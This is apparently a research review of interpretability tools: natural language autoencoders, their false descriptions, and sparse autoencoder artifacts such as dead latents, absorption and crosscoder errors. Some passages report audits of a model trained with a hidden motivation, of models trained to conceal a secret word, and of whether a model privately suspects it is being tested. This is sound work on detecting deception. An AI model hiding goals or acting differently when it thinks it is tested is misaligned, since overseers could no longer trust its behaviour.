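Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to answer questions with known answers, such as what a text is about. Accuracy improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on the classification questions rose from 83% to 86%.

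They also checked whether the verbaliser was passing information through a hidden code in word choice or punctuation. If it were, rewriting the description should ruin the reconstruction. But paraphrasing the text, shuffling its paragraphs or translating it into French lowered explained variance only slightly.

Other tests changed the model's behaviour. In one, Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse"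 or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might just have made that word more likely. In a second experiment, a system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced an edit that made odd numbers more common, and did so more effectively than a random change of the same kind. This is better evidence because the edit named no particular number. However, the model's behaviour in this setting was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

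Investigators have also used NLAs to find facts they could confirm by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched. These references led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In a separate test, automated auditors investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motivation. Anthropic reports that the auditors identified the motivation 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% without them.

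### How often the descriptions are false

The same descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. One description for the rabbit poem mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's themes were true, compared with 28% about named people or things and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

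They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Removing a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim hurt more when the claim was related to the text, so false claims can still carry useful information. The pattern was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more often true, and Anthropic advises users to look for recurring themes and confirm the findings with independent methods.

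Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions, but false claims and badly written passages also became more common. The correlation between explained variance and an index of these two faults was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The index weights the two faults equally, so these correlations do not measure falsehood alone.

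In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported by the text or contradicted it. Yet a judge given only the descriptions picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

An example from Lek and colleagues suggests how a false description can still help reconstruction. A text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave several invented names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The endings of these names resemble the real surname, and a reconstructor could learn to use that resemblance. An informal experiment on a larger Qwen model also suggests that false details can help. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its descriptions had no support in the text, yet swapping these details for others of the same type reduced explained variance by 0.22. Rewriting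 the general content reduced it by only 0.07.

### Starting from false descriptions

Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested how much it matters whether the starting descriptions are true. They used Anthropic's code and Qwen2.5-7B, but in the main experiment they changed Claude's instructions, asking it to write false statements related to each text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. They then trained the NLA as usual and had another Claude model judge how many of the NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

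| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Explained variance after | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start almost caught up with the normal one on reconstruction loss, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible, and the two NLAs' rates of plausible claims differed by a factor of about eleven. This is close to the dogs-and-cooking example, but in a real model. In the normal run, reinforcement learning improved reconstruction but made the claims less plausible.

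Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. First, a few true details may be enough. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when everything else was invented, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to decode.

They also found that NLAs don't keep everything they learn at the start. When Claude ended every description with a demand to destroy Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, the share of descriptions mentioning it fell to 9% within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. Descriptions have limited length, so words that don't help identify the activation waste space. Training therefore removes useless statements, true or false, and can keep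 false ones that are useful.

Zhang and Turner studied one small, fairly old model, with a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. Even their normal NLA was much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6. Yet the Opus NLA had a lower explained variance, 0.61. This is another sign that an NLA can reconstruct better without being more truthful, although a comparison between such different models is weak evidence.

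### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbaliser can give a true description without reading it from the activation, because it is a language model and can fill in an answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on two older kinds of verbaliser. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about the activations from a whole text. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a prompt and involves no training. Li and colleagues compared both with a baseline in which the same model received the question and the original text but no activations. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

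| Method | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The baseline did at least as well as either verbaliser, so good performance on these questions is not evidence that a verbaliser's output contains anything beyond what is in the input. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the original text from the activations and then answered the questions from the recovered text. This method matched LIT on most tasks.

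To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbaliser's, researchers invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and taught these facts only to the target model. Both verbalisers scored zero on all six kinds of question, even though the target model had learned the answers. The researchers then taught the facts only to the verbaliser. Accuracy should have been near zero, since the target's activations could not contain the answers, but it ranged from 0.12 to 0.50. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky, because each question had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes produces many outputs per question, so the zero scores in the first arrangement are the stronger evidence.

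Li and colleagues used models with eight billion parameters and did not test NLAs. An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model, so the two usually contain the same knowledge. This makes the verbaliser's descriptions more likely to be right, but it also makes their source harder to identify. In Anthropic's auditing test, the verbaliser was a copy of the model with the hidden motivation. When its descriptions named the fictional study behind that motivation, the information could have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights. Either source is useful to an auditor, because the target model contains the same knowledge. But a researcher can't conclude from the description alone that the target model was using that knowledge at the word the activation came from.

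The same problem affects Anthropic's tests of whether Opus 4.6 privately suspects that it is being tested. When researchers made the prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often. This would happen if the descriptions tracked the model's suspicion, but also if the verbaliser described only the text, because a realistic prompt contains fewer signs of a test. In another experiment, the researchers kept the prompts the same and added a direction associated with testing to the activations. The descriptions then mentioned testing more often, which is harder to explain by the prompt and shows that the verbaliser can detect that direction.

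Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide more favourable evidence. They studied models trained to conceal a secret word, and gave an NLA the difference between each altered model's activations and the original's. Its descriptions revealed the word for most of the altered models. Subtracting the original's activations removes much of what both models take from the text. An NLA made for the original model would also contain no prior information about the secret, so the activations are the most likely source of the word.

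### Attempts to reduce false claims

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. When a description fits several activations, the best the reconstructor can do is to point towards their average. For activations of length one, the lowest possible expected loss is

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert H-u\rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[H\mid z]\rVert$$

where $H$ is the unknown activation, $u$ is the reconstructor's guess and $z$ is the description. Suppose $H$ can point up, down, left or right with equal probability. A true description that says "horizontal" eliminates half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions together, so the loss is 2 with or without the description. The verbaliser gets no reward for this useful and true statement.

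Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" settles the matter, and the verbaliser earns a reward. The table shows the percentage of claims that the text did not support or contradicted:

| Target model | Anthropic's release | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
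|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | (none) | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the standard ones for answering questions, but most of their claims were still false. The new loss rewards more kinds of information but doesn't require any of it to be true.

A more direct approach is to reward truth. In the informal Qwen experiment, the researcher added a reward term for the share of a description's names and numbers that appeared in the text. Over 800 steps, that share rose from 12% to 42% while explained variance stayed at about 0.42, so the false details weren't needed for that level of reconstruction. However, this method can check only claims about the text, not statements such as "the model suspects a test", which are the kind auditors most want to rely on. Lek and colleagues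 also caution that supervision from the text could draw descriptions away from what the activations contain.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) proposes training the target model so that its activations are easier to decode. The paper also tests descriptions one claim at a time, by reversing a claim and measuring how far the reconstruction score falls. The score is 0 for a reconstruction at chance level and 1 for a perfect one, and the drop is the claim's grounding. If reversing "the speaker is angry" lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.5, that claim's grounding would be 0.3. A claim with no grounding contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so a good overall score does not support it. But a grounded claim can still be false, because the reconstruction can depend on the wording of a false statement, as it did on the word "cooking" in the example about dogs.

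### What a low error supports

A low error is good evidence that a set of latents or a description preserves most of the variance in the activations for the kind of text tested. If the KL divergence is low too, the reconstruction can reasonably stand in for the activation when researchers study the model's predictions on similar text. Neither result identifies the network's own features, since two different pairs of directions could both reconstruct (2, 1) exactly. To support a claim about those features, researchers need to test a prediction on which the rival codes differ, such as the effect of changing one part.

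An average error can also be low when the most important part is missing. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000, and when active it contributes as much squared length as the average variance of an activation. An SAE that lacks this feature loses only about 0.001 percentage points of explained variance. If the feature were involved in deception, an auditor looking at the score would never notice that it was missing. The auditor would need to measure the error on inputs where the model might deceive, instead of averaging over ordinary text.

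## Which latents come from the training procedure and not from the model?

An SAE's average error reveals little about its individual latents. Some latents never activate, and others fail to activate on inputs that match their descriptions perfectly. Researchers have traced many of these oddities to the training loss or the random initialization.

### Why dead latents stay dead

Researchers call a latent dead if it never or almost never activates on the data they examine. In a large dictionary, most latents can be dead. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activation, found that up to 90% of latents died when training included no measures to prevent it. It also cites an earlier SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

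A dead latent tends to stay dead because training can't adjust it. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. Suppose latent $i$ has encoder weights $w_i$, bias $b_i$ and value $z_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$. The gradient for its encoder weights is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}\;\mathbf{1}[\,w_i \cdot x + b_i > 0\,]\;x$$

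The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the latent is active and 0 when it isn't. If the latent is inactive on every input, the gradient is always zero. Its dictionary direction gets no gradient either, because that gradient is multiplied by $z_i$. In an SAE that keeps only the *k* largest latents, a latent can also stay inactive even with a score above zero, if *k* others always score higher.

Researchers have tried several ways to revive dead latents. Resampling resets their weights at intervals to point towards directions that the SAE reconstructs badly. Ghost gradients come from an extra reconstruction that treats the dead latents as if they were active, so that their weights receive a gradient. An auxiliary loss called AuxK trains the highest-scoring dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With AuxK and a better encoder initialization, only 7% of the 16 million latents were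 dead in the largest SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

### A cause that precedes training

How well these remedies work depends on the network. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares identical SAEs trained on several kinds of network. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. On ESM3, another protein model, the share ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the layer.

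They found that most of the dead latents were already dead before the first training step. In the affected layers, a few dimensions have large values that hardly change from one input to the next. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent whose random starting weight on that dimension is 0.01 gets a constant +10 and activates on every input, while one with a weight of −0.01 never activates because it gets −10, which is too large for the other dimensions to offset.

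In general, a latent's score before the ReLU splits into a constant shift and a varying signal:

$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, and the biases are zero at the start. Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

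where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. The starting weights are random directions of length one in $d$ dimensions. Across latents, the shifts therefore follow roughly a normal distribution with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Across inputs, one latent's signal has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. So $\gamma$ is the spread of the shifts divided by the spread of the signals, and the number of dimensions cancels out.

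A latent survives if at least one input has a signal large enough to overcome a negative shift. Among 100,000 inputs, the largest signal should be about 4.26 standard deviations above zero. Call this number $C$. A latent is dead if its shift is more than $C$ signal standard deviations below zero, which is the same as $C/\gamma$ shift standard deviations. The expected share of dead latents is

$$P(\text{dead through ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

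where $\Phi(a)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $a$.

Top-k selection sets a higher bar. When $\gamma$ is large, the latents with the largest shifts win on almost every input. To be among the top 64 of 8,192, a latent needs a shift about 2.42 standard deviations above average. Calling this number $t_k$, the share that never makes the top *k* is

$$P(\text{dead through top-}k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

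AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15, so $C/\gamma$ is 4.26/15, or 0.284. The ReLU formula predicts that $\Phi(-0.284)$, or about 39%, of latents are dead. The top-k formula predicts $\Phi(2.42-0.284) = \Phi(2.136)$, or about 98%, including the 39% from the ReLU formula. Simon and colleagues also observed 98% before training. The 72% is lower because it describes a trained SAE, in which some latents had revived. At a $\gamma$ of 1, the ReLU formula predicts one dead latent in 100,000.

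### Testing the explanation

Simon and colleagues compared $\gamma$ with the share of latents dead at the start in 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, was 0.82 for death through ReLU and 0.89 for death through top-k selection. The ReLU formula overestimated death in some layers of the protein models, where occasional extreme signals activated latents that it counted as dead.

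These correlations depend on how $\gamma$ is measured. Simon and colleagues normalised each activation first, so that inputs with unusually large activations wouldn't inflate $\sigma$. Normalising is justified because multiplying an activation by a positive number doesn't change which latents score highest. But without this step, the correlation in the vision model DINOv3-7B reversed to −0.61, so someone repeating the test with raw activations could reach the opposite conclusion.

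Removing the suspected cause is a stronger test. Mean-centring subtracts a typical activation from every input before encoding and adds it back after decoding, which removes the shift. The table shows the share of latents dead before training, in SAEs with 8,192 latents and 64 active at a time:

| Model | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| ESM3 (proteins) | 83% | near 0% |
| AlphaFold3 (proteins) | 98% | under 5% |
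| ModernBERT (text), layer 16 | 55% | 0% |
| Evo1 (DNA) | 96% | 73% |

Evo1 is an exception because four of its 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Only latents aligned with those few directions can become active, with or without an offset. Whitening the activations evened out the variance and reduced the share of dead latents to zero. The share of dead latents also depends on which centre is subtracted. In ModernBERT, subtracting the mean raised it to 89%, because a few extreme activations pull the mean away from typical ones. The 0% in the table comes from subtracting the geometric median, which extreme values hardly affect.

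Training can remove the offset by itself, but slowly, because an SAE's bias can learn the average activation. In experiments with artificial activations, latents that were dead because of the ReLU revived only as the bias approached the average, and never if the researchers froze it. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps. AuxK didn't speed up revival because it also applies a ReLU, so latents with negative scores get no gradient from it.

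### What a count of dead latents reveals

A high count of dead latents is a sign that the activations have a large offset or vary in only a few directions, or that the training settings were too harsh. Even in a centred SAE for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the strongest sparsity penalty that Simon and colleagues tried left about 80% of the latents dead.

The count doesn't measure how many concepts a network represents. Subtracting a constant from AlphaFold3's activations removes no information about any protein, yet it leaves almost no dead latents in the dictionary. A researcher who inferred from the 72% that AlphaFold3 has fewer features than GPT-2 would be mistaking an effect of the SAE's initialization for a property of the model.

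The network may also represent concepts that are missing from the live latents. Simon and colleagues checked SAEs for ESM3 against 187 known biological concepts. An uncentred SAE with 8,192 latents captured 73 of them, while a centred one with 2,048 captured 100, so at least some of the concepts the larger SAE missed were present in the activations.

### Absorption

A live latent can also miss inputs that it should respond to. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed how the sparsity penalty causes this when one feature always accompanies another. For instance, the feature for the word "short" always occurs with the feature for words that start with S.

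Suppose a network gives every word that starts with S the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the word is "short". The activation for "snake" is (1, 0) and the activation for "short" is (1, 1). One possible dictionary contains the network's two directions. Another replaces (0, 1) with a mixture, (0.71, 0.71), which also has length one. Both reconstruct both words exactly:

| Word | Latent values with the true directions | Latent values with the mixture |
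|---|---|---|
| "snake" | "starts with S" 1 | "starts with S" 1 |
| "short" | "starts with S" 1, "short" 1 | "short" 1.41 |
| Total for "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

The mixture has the lower sparsity penalty because it uses one latent for "short" instead of two. The encoder can give the "starts with S" latent the weights (1, −1), which produce 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". The "short" latent has absorbed the information that the word starts with S, so an analyst would see a latent that responds to words starting with S, with an unexplained exception.

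Chanin and colleagues proved that, for features arranged like this, the loss keeps falling as absorption increases. They also trained a small SAE on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one could occur only alongside another, absorption appeared only between those two. Absorption was weaker but still present when the dependent feature occurred alone 5% of the time.

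The same exception exists in a public SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S", but it does not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, activates instead. Its direction is about a fifth as similar to a "starts with S" probe as latent 6510's is, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than zeroing any other latent did. This effect largely disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before zeroing it.

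The model encodes that "short" starts with S, so the exception is an artifact of the SAE. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent replaces it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, found that several latents often combine to replace the missing part.

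If the dictionary has a narrower latent for false invoices, a general "deception" latent could fail to activate when a model writes a false invoice, so its inactivity would not be evidence of honesty.

Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a category into parts. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l. An analyst who finds both can recombine them into the full category, because the division follows a rule.

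### Gaps with other causes

Training can also produce gaps without absorption. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) studies SAEs trained on vision models that divide a picture into small square patches. A latent that seems to mean "grass" often fails to activate on patches in the middle of a lawn, where other latents activate instead.

An ordinary SAE's loss adds up the error and penalty for each patch separately, regardless of where the patches are in the image. A latent that covers a lawn in scattered pieces is therefore penalised no more than one that covers it continuously. Mencattini and colleagues added a term that encourages neighbouring patches to share latents. On artificial data with known concepts, this improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings. On a real vision model, DINOv2, the latents matched objects better, but reconstruction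 became somewhat worse, mainly in fine detail. Some of the improvement on real images could come from the added term rather than from DINOv2, since a loss that rewards continuous regions will tend to produce them. The artificial data are better evidence, although they were generated with the same spatial structure that the added term encourages.

Top-k selection can make latents near its cutoff drop out when a text is reworded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the latents active on the original were still active. In GPT-2, raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the average survival rate of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference. Latents just above the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it, so small changes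 in wording were enough to reorder latents with similar activations.

Some of those rare latents may legitimately track wording, which a paraphrase changes. But if the result holds for latents that track meaning, choosing how many latents are active involves a tradeoff between absorption and instability. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption when fewer latents were active, and Huang and colleagues found less stable latents when more were active.

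### Latents for "red triangle"

The sparsity penalty can also merge features when neither implies the other. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. If each latent matches one direction, a red triangle activates two latents, but a single "red triangle" latent can reconstruct it with a lower penalty, as the mixture did for "short". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes this example to Wattenberg and Viégas and connects it to features that often occur together.

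Combined latents give this saving even when colour and shape are unrelated, but they take up more of the dictionary. Three colours and three shapes need six latents if represented separately and nine if represented as combinations. With ten of each, the numbers are 20 and 100. Training a small dictionary therefore favours separate latents, while a large dictionary has room for the combinations. If triangles are usually red, a combined latent can help even in a small dictionary.

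A toy experiment can reveal an artifact only if its designer has correctly identified the true features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports an experiment with two-dimensional artificial data built from features that occur in combination. A reader objected that the combinations were the best description of one of the two datasets, and one of the researchers agreed that the SAE had therefore not made a mistake there.

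Nobody has such a list for a language model. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of a first one, and found that a latent for "Einstein" could be split into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This shows that the direction can be written as a combination, but the network might still represent Einstein as a unit. A better test would use a combination absent from the SAE's training data. If the network represents colour and shape separately, it should handle a green triangle correctly even if the dictionary has no latent for one.

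### The encoder or the dictionary?

Researchers disagree about which part of an SAE causes these faults. An SAE's encoder applies the same fixed calculation to every input, which is fast but may not find the best latent values. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) attribute the faults to this shortcut in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*. They report that greater sparsity typically worsens several faults together, including absorption, splitting and dead latents. Methods that rely wholly or partly on a separate search for the best latent values for each input significantly reduced the faults.

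Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) attribute SAEs' failure on new combinations of known factors to the dictionary, according to a summary from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Replacing the encoder with a separate search for each input didn't fix this as long as the dictionary stayed the same. With a good dictionary, the problem was solvable at every scale they tested.

The example of "short" supports the second view, at least for absorption. The mixed dictionary has the lower penalty even when every latent value is optimal, so a perfect encoder would not remove the incentive. A poor encoder could still increase absorption, which would explain why Sun, Wang and Hu got better results by replacing it.

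### Latents that seem new after chat training

Developers turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat model by further training. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE for comparing the two models. It takes both models' activations on the same text and computes one shared list of latent values, but each latent has two dictionary directions, one for each model. If a latent's direction for the base model has shrunk to zero length, the latent appears to represent something that chat training introduced.

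Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this inference often fails. The original crosscoder adds a penalty of

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

where $f_j$ is the value of latent $j$, and $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ are its two directions. Researchers compare the two lengths with a score:

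$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

A score near 0.5 means the latent is about equally important in both models, and a score from 0.9 to 1 marks it as "chat-only".

Complete shrinkage can produce a false chat-only latent. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, its latent value is 1 whenever it is present, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. If the base direction has length $b$, the concept adds $(0.3-b)^2 + 0.8b$ to the base model's part of the loss. This is lowest at $b = 0$, because increasing $b$ raises the penalty by more than it reduces the error. The chat direction shrinks only from 1 to 0.6. The latent therefore gets a score of 1, although the concept's real strengths would give 0.85. The base model's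 representation of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

The other way is latent decoupling, in which different latents reconstruct the base model's version of a concept. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both models. A shared latent has a penalty of λ × (1 + 1). A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same direction, active on the same text, each have a penalty of λ × 1. The totals are equal, so using the shared latent does not lower the loss. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

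To detect both errors, they calculated the scaling factor that best fits each chat-only latent to the base model's activations, then divided it by the same factor for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Applying the test to the base model's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, and applying it to the reconstruction reveals decoupling.

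A crosscoder of the original kind, trained on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. The penalty caused much of the neat separation of the scores into base-only, shared and chat-only groups.

The fix was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK selection, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents across a batch of texts. This puts no direct pressure on a direction to shrink, and it makes duplicate latents wasteful because each one takes a place that another latent could use. Most of the chat-only latents in the new crosscoder passed the test, including latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and several kinds of refusal.

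Minder and colleagues also added chat-only latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the higher-scoring half of these latents removed 50% of the difference in predictions near the start of a reply, while adding the lower-scoring half removed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half.

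Even the improved crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that the model now uses in different situations. It also misses much of the difference in behaviour between the base and chat models. Over whole replies, the chat model's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of that difference as the reconstruction did.

### Dense latents

An SAE is supposed to use each latent rarely, yet some latents are active on 10–50% of tokens. These dense latents are hard to describe from examples, and researchers suspected they were failures of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the part of activation space covered by an SAE's dense latents and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents.

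As a control, they removed the space covered by an equal number of ordinary latents, and dense latents appeared as before. The result held for two dictionary sizes, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents. If the training procedure produced dense latents regardless of the activations, the SAE trained with the dense latents' space removed should have had them too.

The SAE's design affects the form of dense latents, which tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. The ReLU prevents a latent's value from being negative, so an SAE needs two latents to describe a quantity that can be positive or negative. For example, one latent can represent $+3u$ along a direction $u$, and the other can represent $-3u$. The variation along $u$ is present in the network's activations, but the split into two latents comes from the ReLU.

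Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also identified what some of the dense latents do. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which is always relevant to predicting the next word. Others raise or lower the probability of many tokens with the same first letter. For one of these, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens began with R.

Another group of latents has little direct effect on which token the model predicts but can affect how certain it is. Removing the direction of one of these latents changed the model's uncertainty much more than removing the direction of a typical random latent. The effect shrank when the researchers held a scaling step near the model's output fixed, which suggests that the model uses the direction through that step. Some other latents in the group had a negligible effect, so their function remains unknown.

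The evidence is weaker for dense latents that seem to change their meaning from text to text. One pair appeared to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Pushing the activations towards one latent of a pair often shifted the model's continuation towards the matching topic. A language model that judged the continuations labelled 2–5% of cases unclear when it was given examples from the same text, and 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. These latents might mark the current topic, as the researchers suggest, or track a general property that nobody has described.

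Some dense latents may still be artifacts of an offset. Simon and colleagues showed that latents aligned with a large average activation are active on almost every input from the start. The removal experiment can't rule this out, because it removes the constant part of the activations along with the varying part. To test for it, a researcher could centre the activations and retrain the SAE. A dense latent that tracks position in a sentence should remain, while one that represents only the offset should disappear.

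## Would a second run find the same features?

An SAE starts from random weights, set by a seed that is unrelated to the network under study. Researchers can train a second SAE on the same activations with a different seed and see which latents reappear. Anything that changes with the seed comes at least partly from the SAE.

### Matching two dictionaries

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one run need not match latent 500 in the next. Researchers first have to match latents across runs, usually by the cosine similarity of their dictionary directions. The simplest rule pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but this can match several latents to the same one. One-to-one assignment avoids this by using each latent at most once and choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity.

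In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) use one-to-one assignment twice, once for the encoder weights and once for the dictionary directions. They count a feature as shared only if both assignments choose the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. An earlier post from EleutherAI, the research group where they work, justifies the cutoff by reporting that it excluded over 99% of the latents for which the two assignments disagreed. The post also reports that matching dictionaries of 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory. The nearest-neighbour rule needs less computation and gives almost the same answer. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, the sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98%.

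Unrelated dictionaries also have some similarity, because the search picks the best of thousands of candidates. For $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the best match has a similarity of about

$$\frac{E_n}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $E_n$ is the expected largest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With 8,192 latents in 512 dimensions, this is 3.8/22.6, or about 0.17. Real dictionaries have clusters, which random directions lack, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a stricter baseline. They rotated one whole dictionary at random, which kept its clusters but destroyed any correspondence with the other. No pair then reached 0.7.

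Some researchers report the average similarity instead of the share of latents above a cutoff, and the two measures can give different impressions. Suppose every latent in one comparison has a best match with similarity 0.65, while in another, half the latents have a perfect match and half have a best match of 0.3. Both comparisons average 0.65, but with a cutoff of 0.7, the first pair of dictionaries shares no latents and the second shares half.

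### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose, who first circulated their results in January 2025, trained SAEs on Pythia, GPT-2, SmolLM and Llama models. The SAEs in each comparison saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their random seeds. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on a feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately) of the 160-million-parameter Pythia, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

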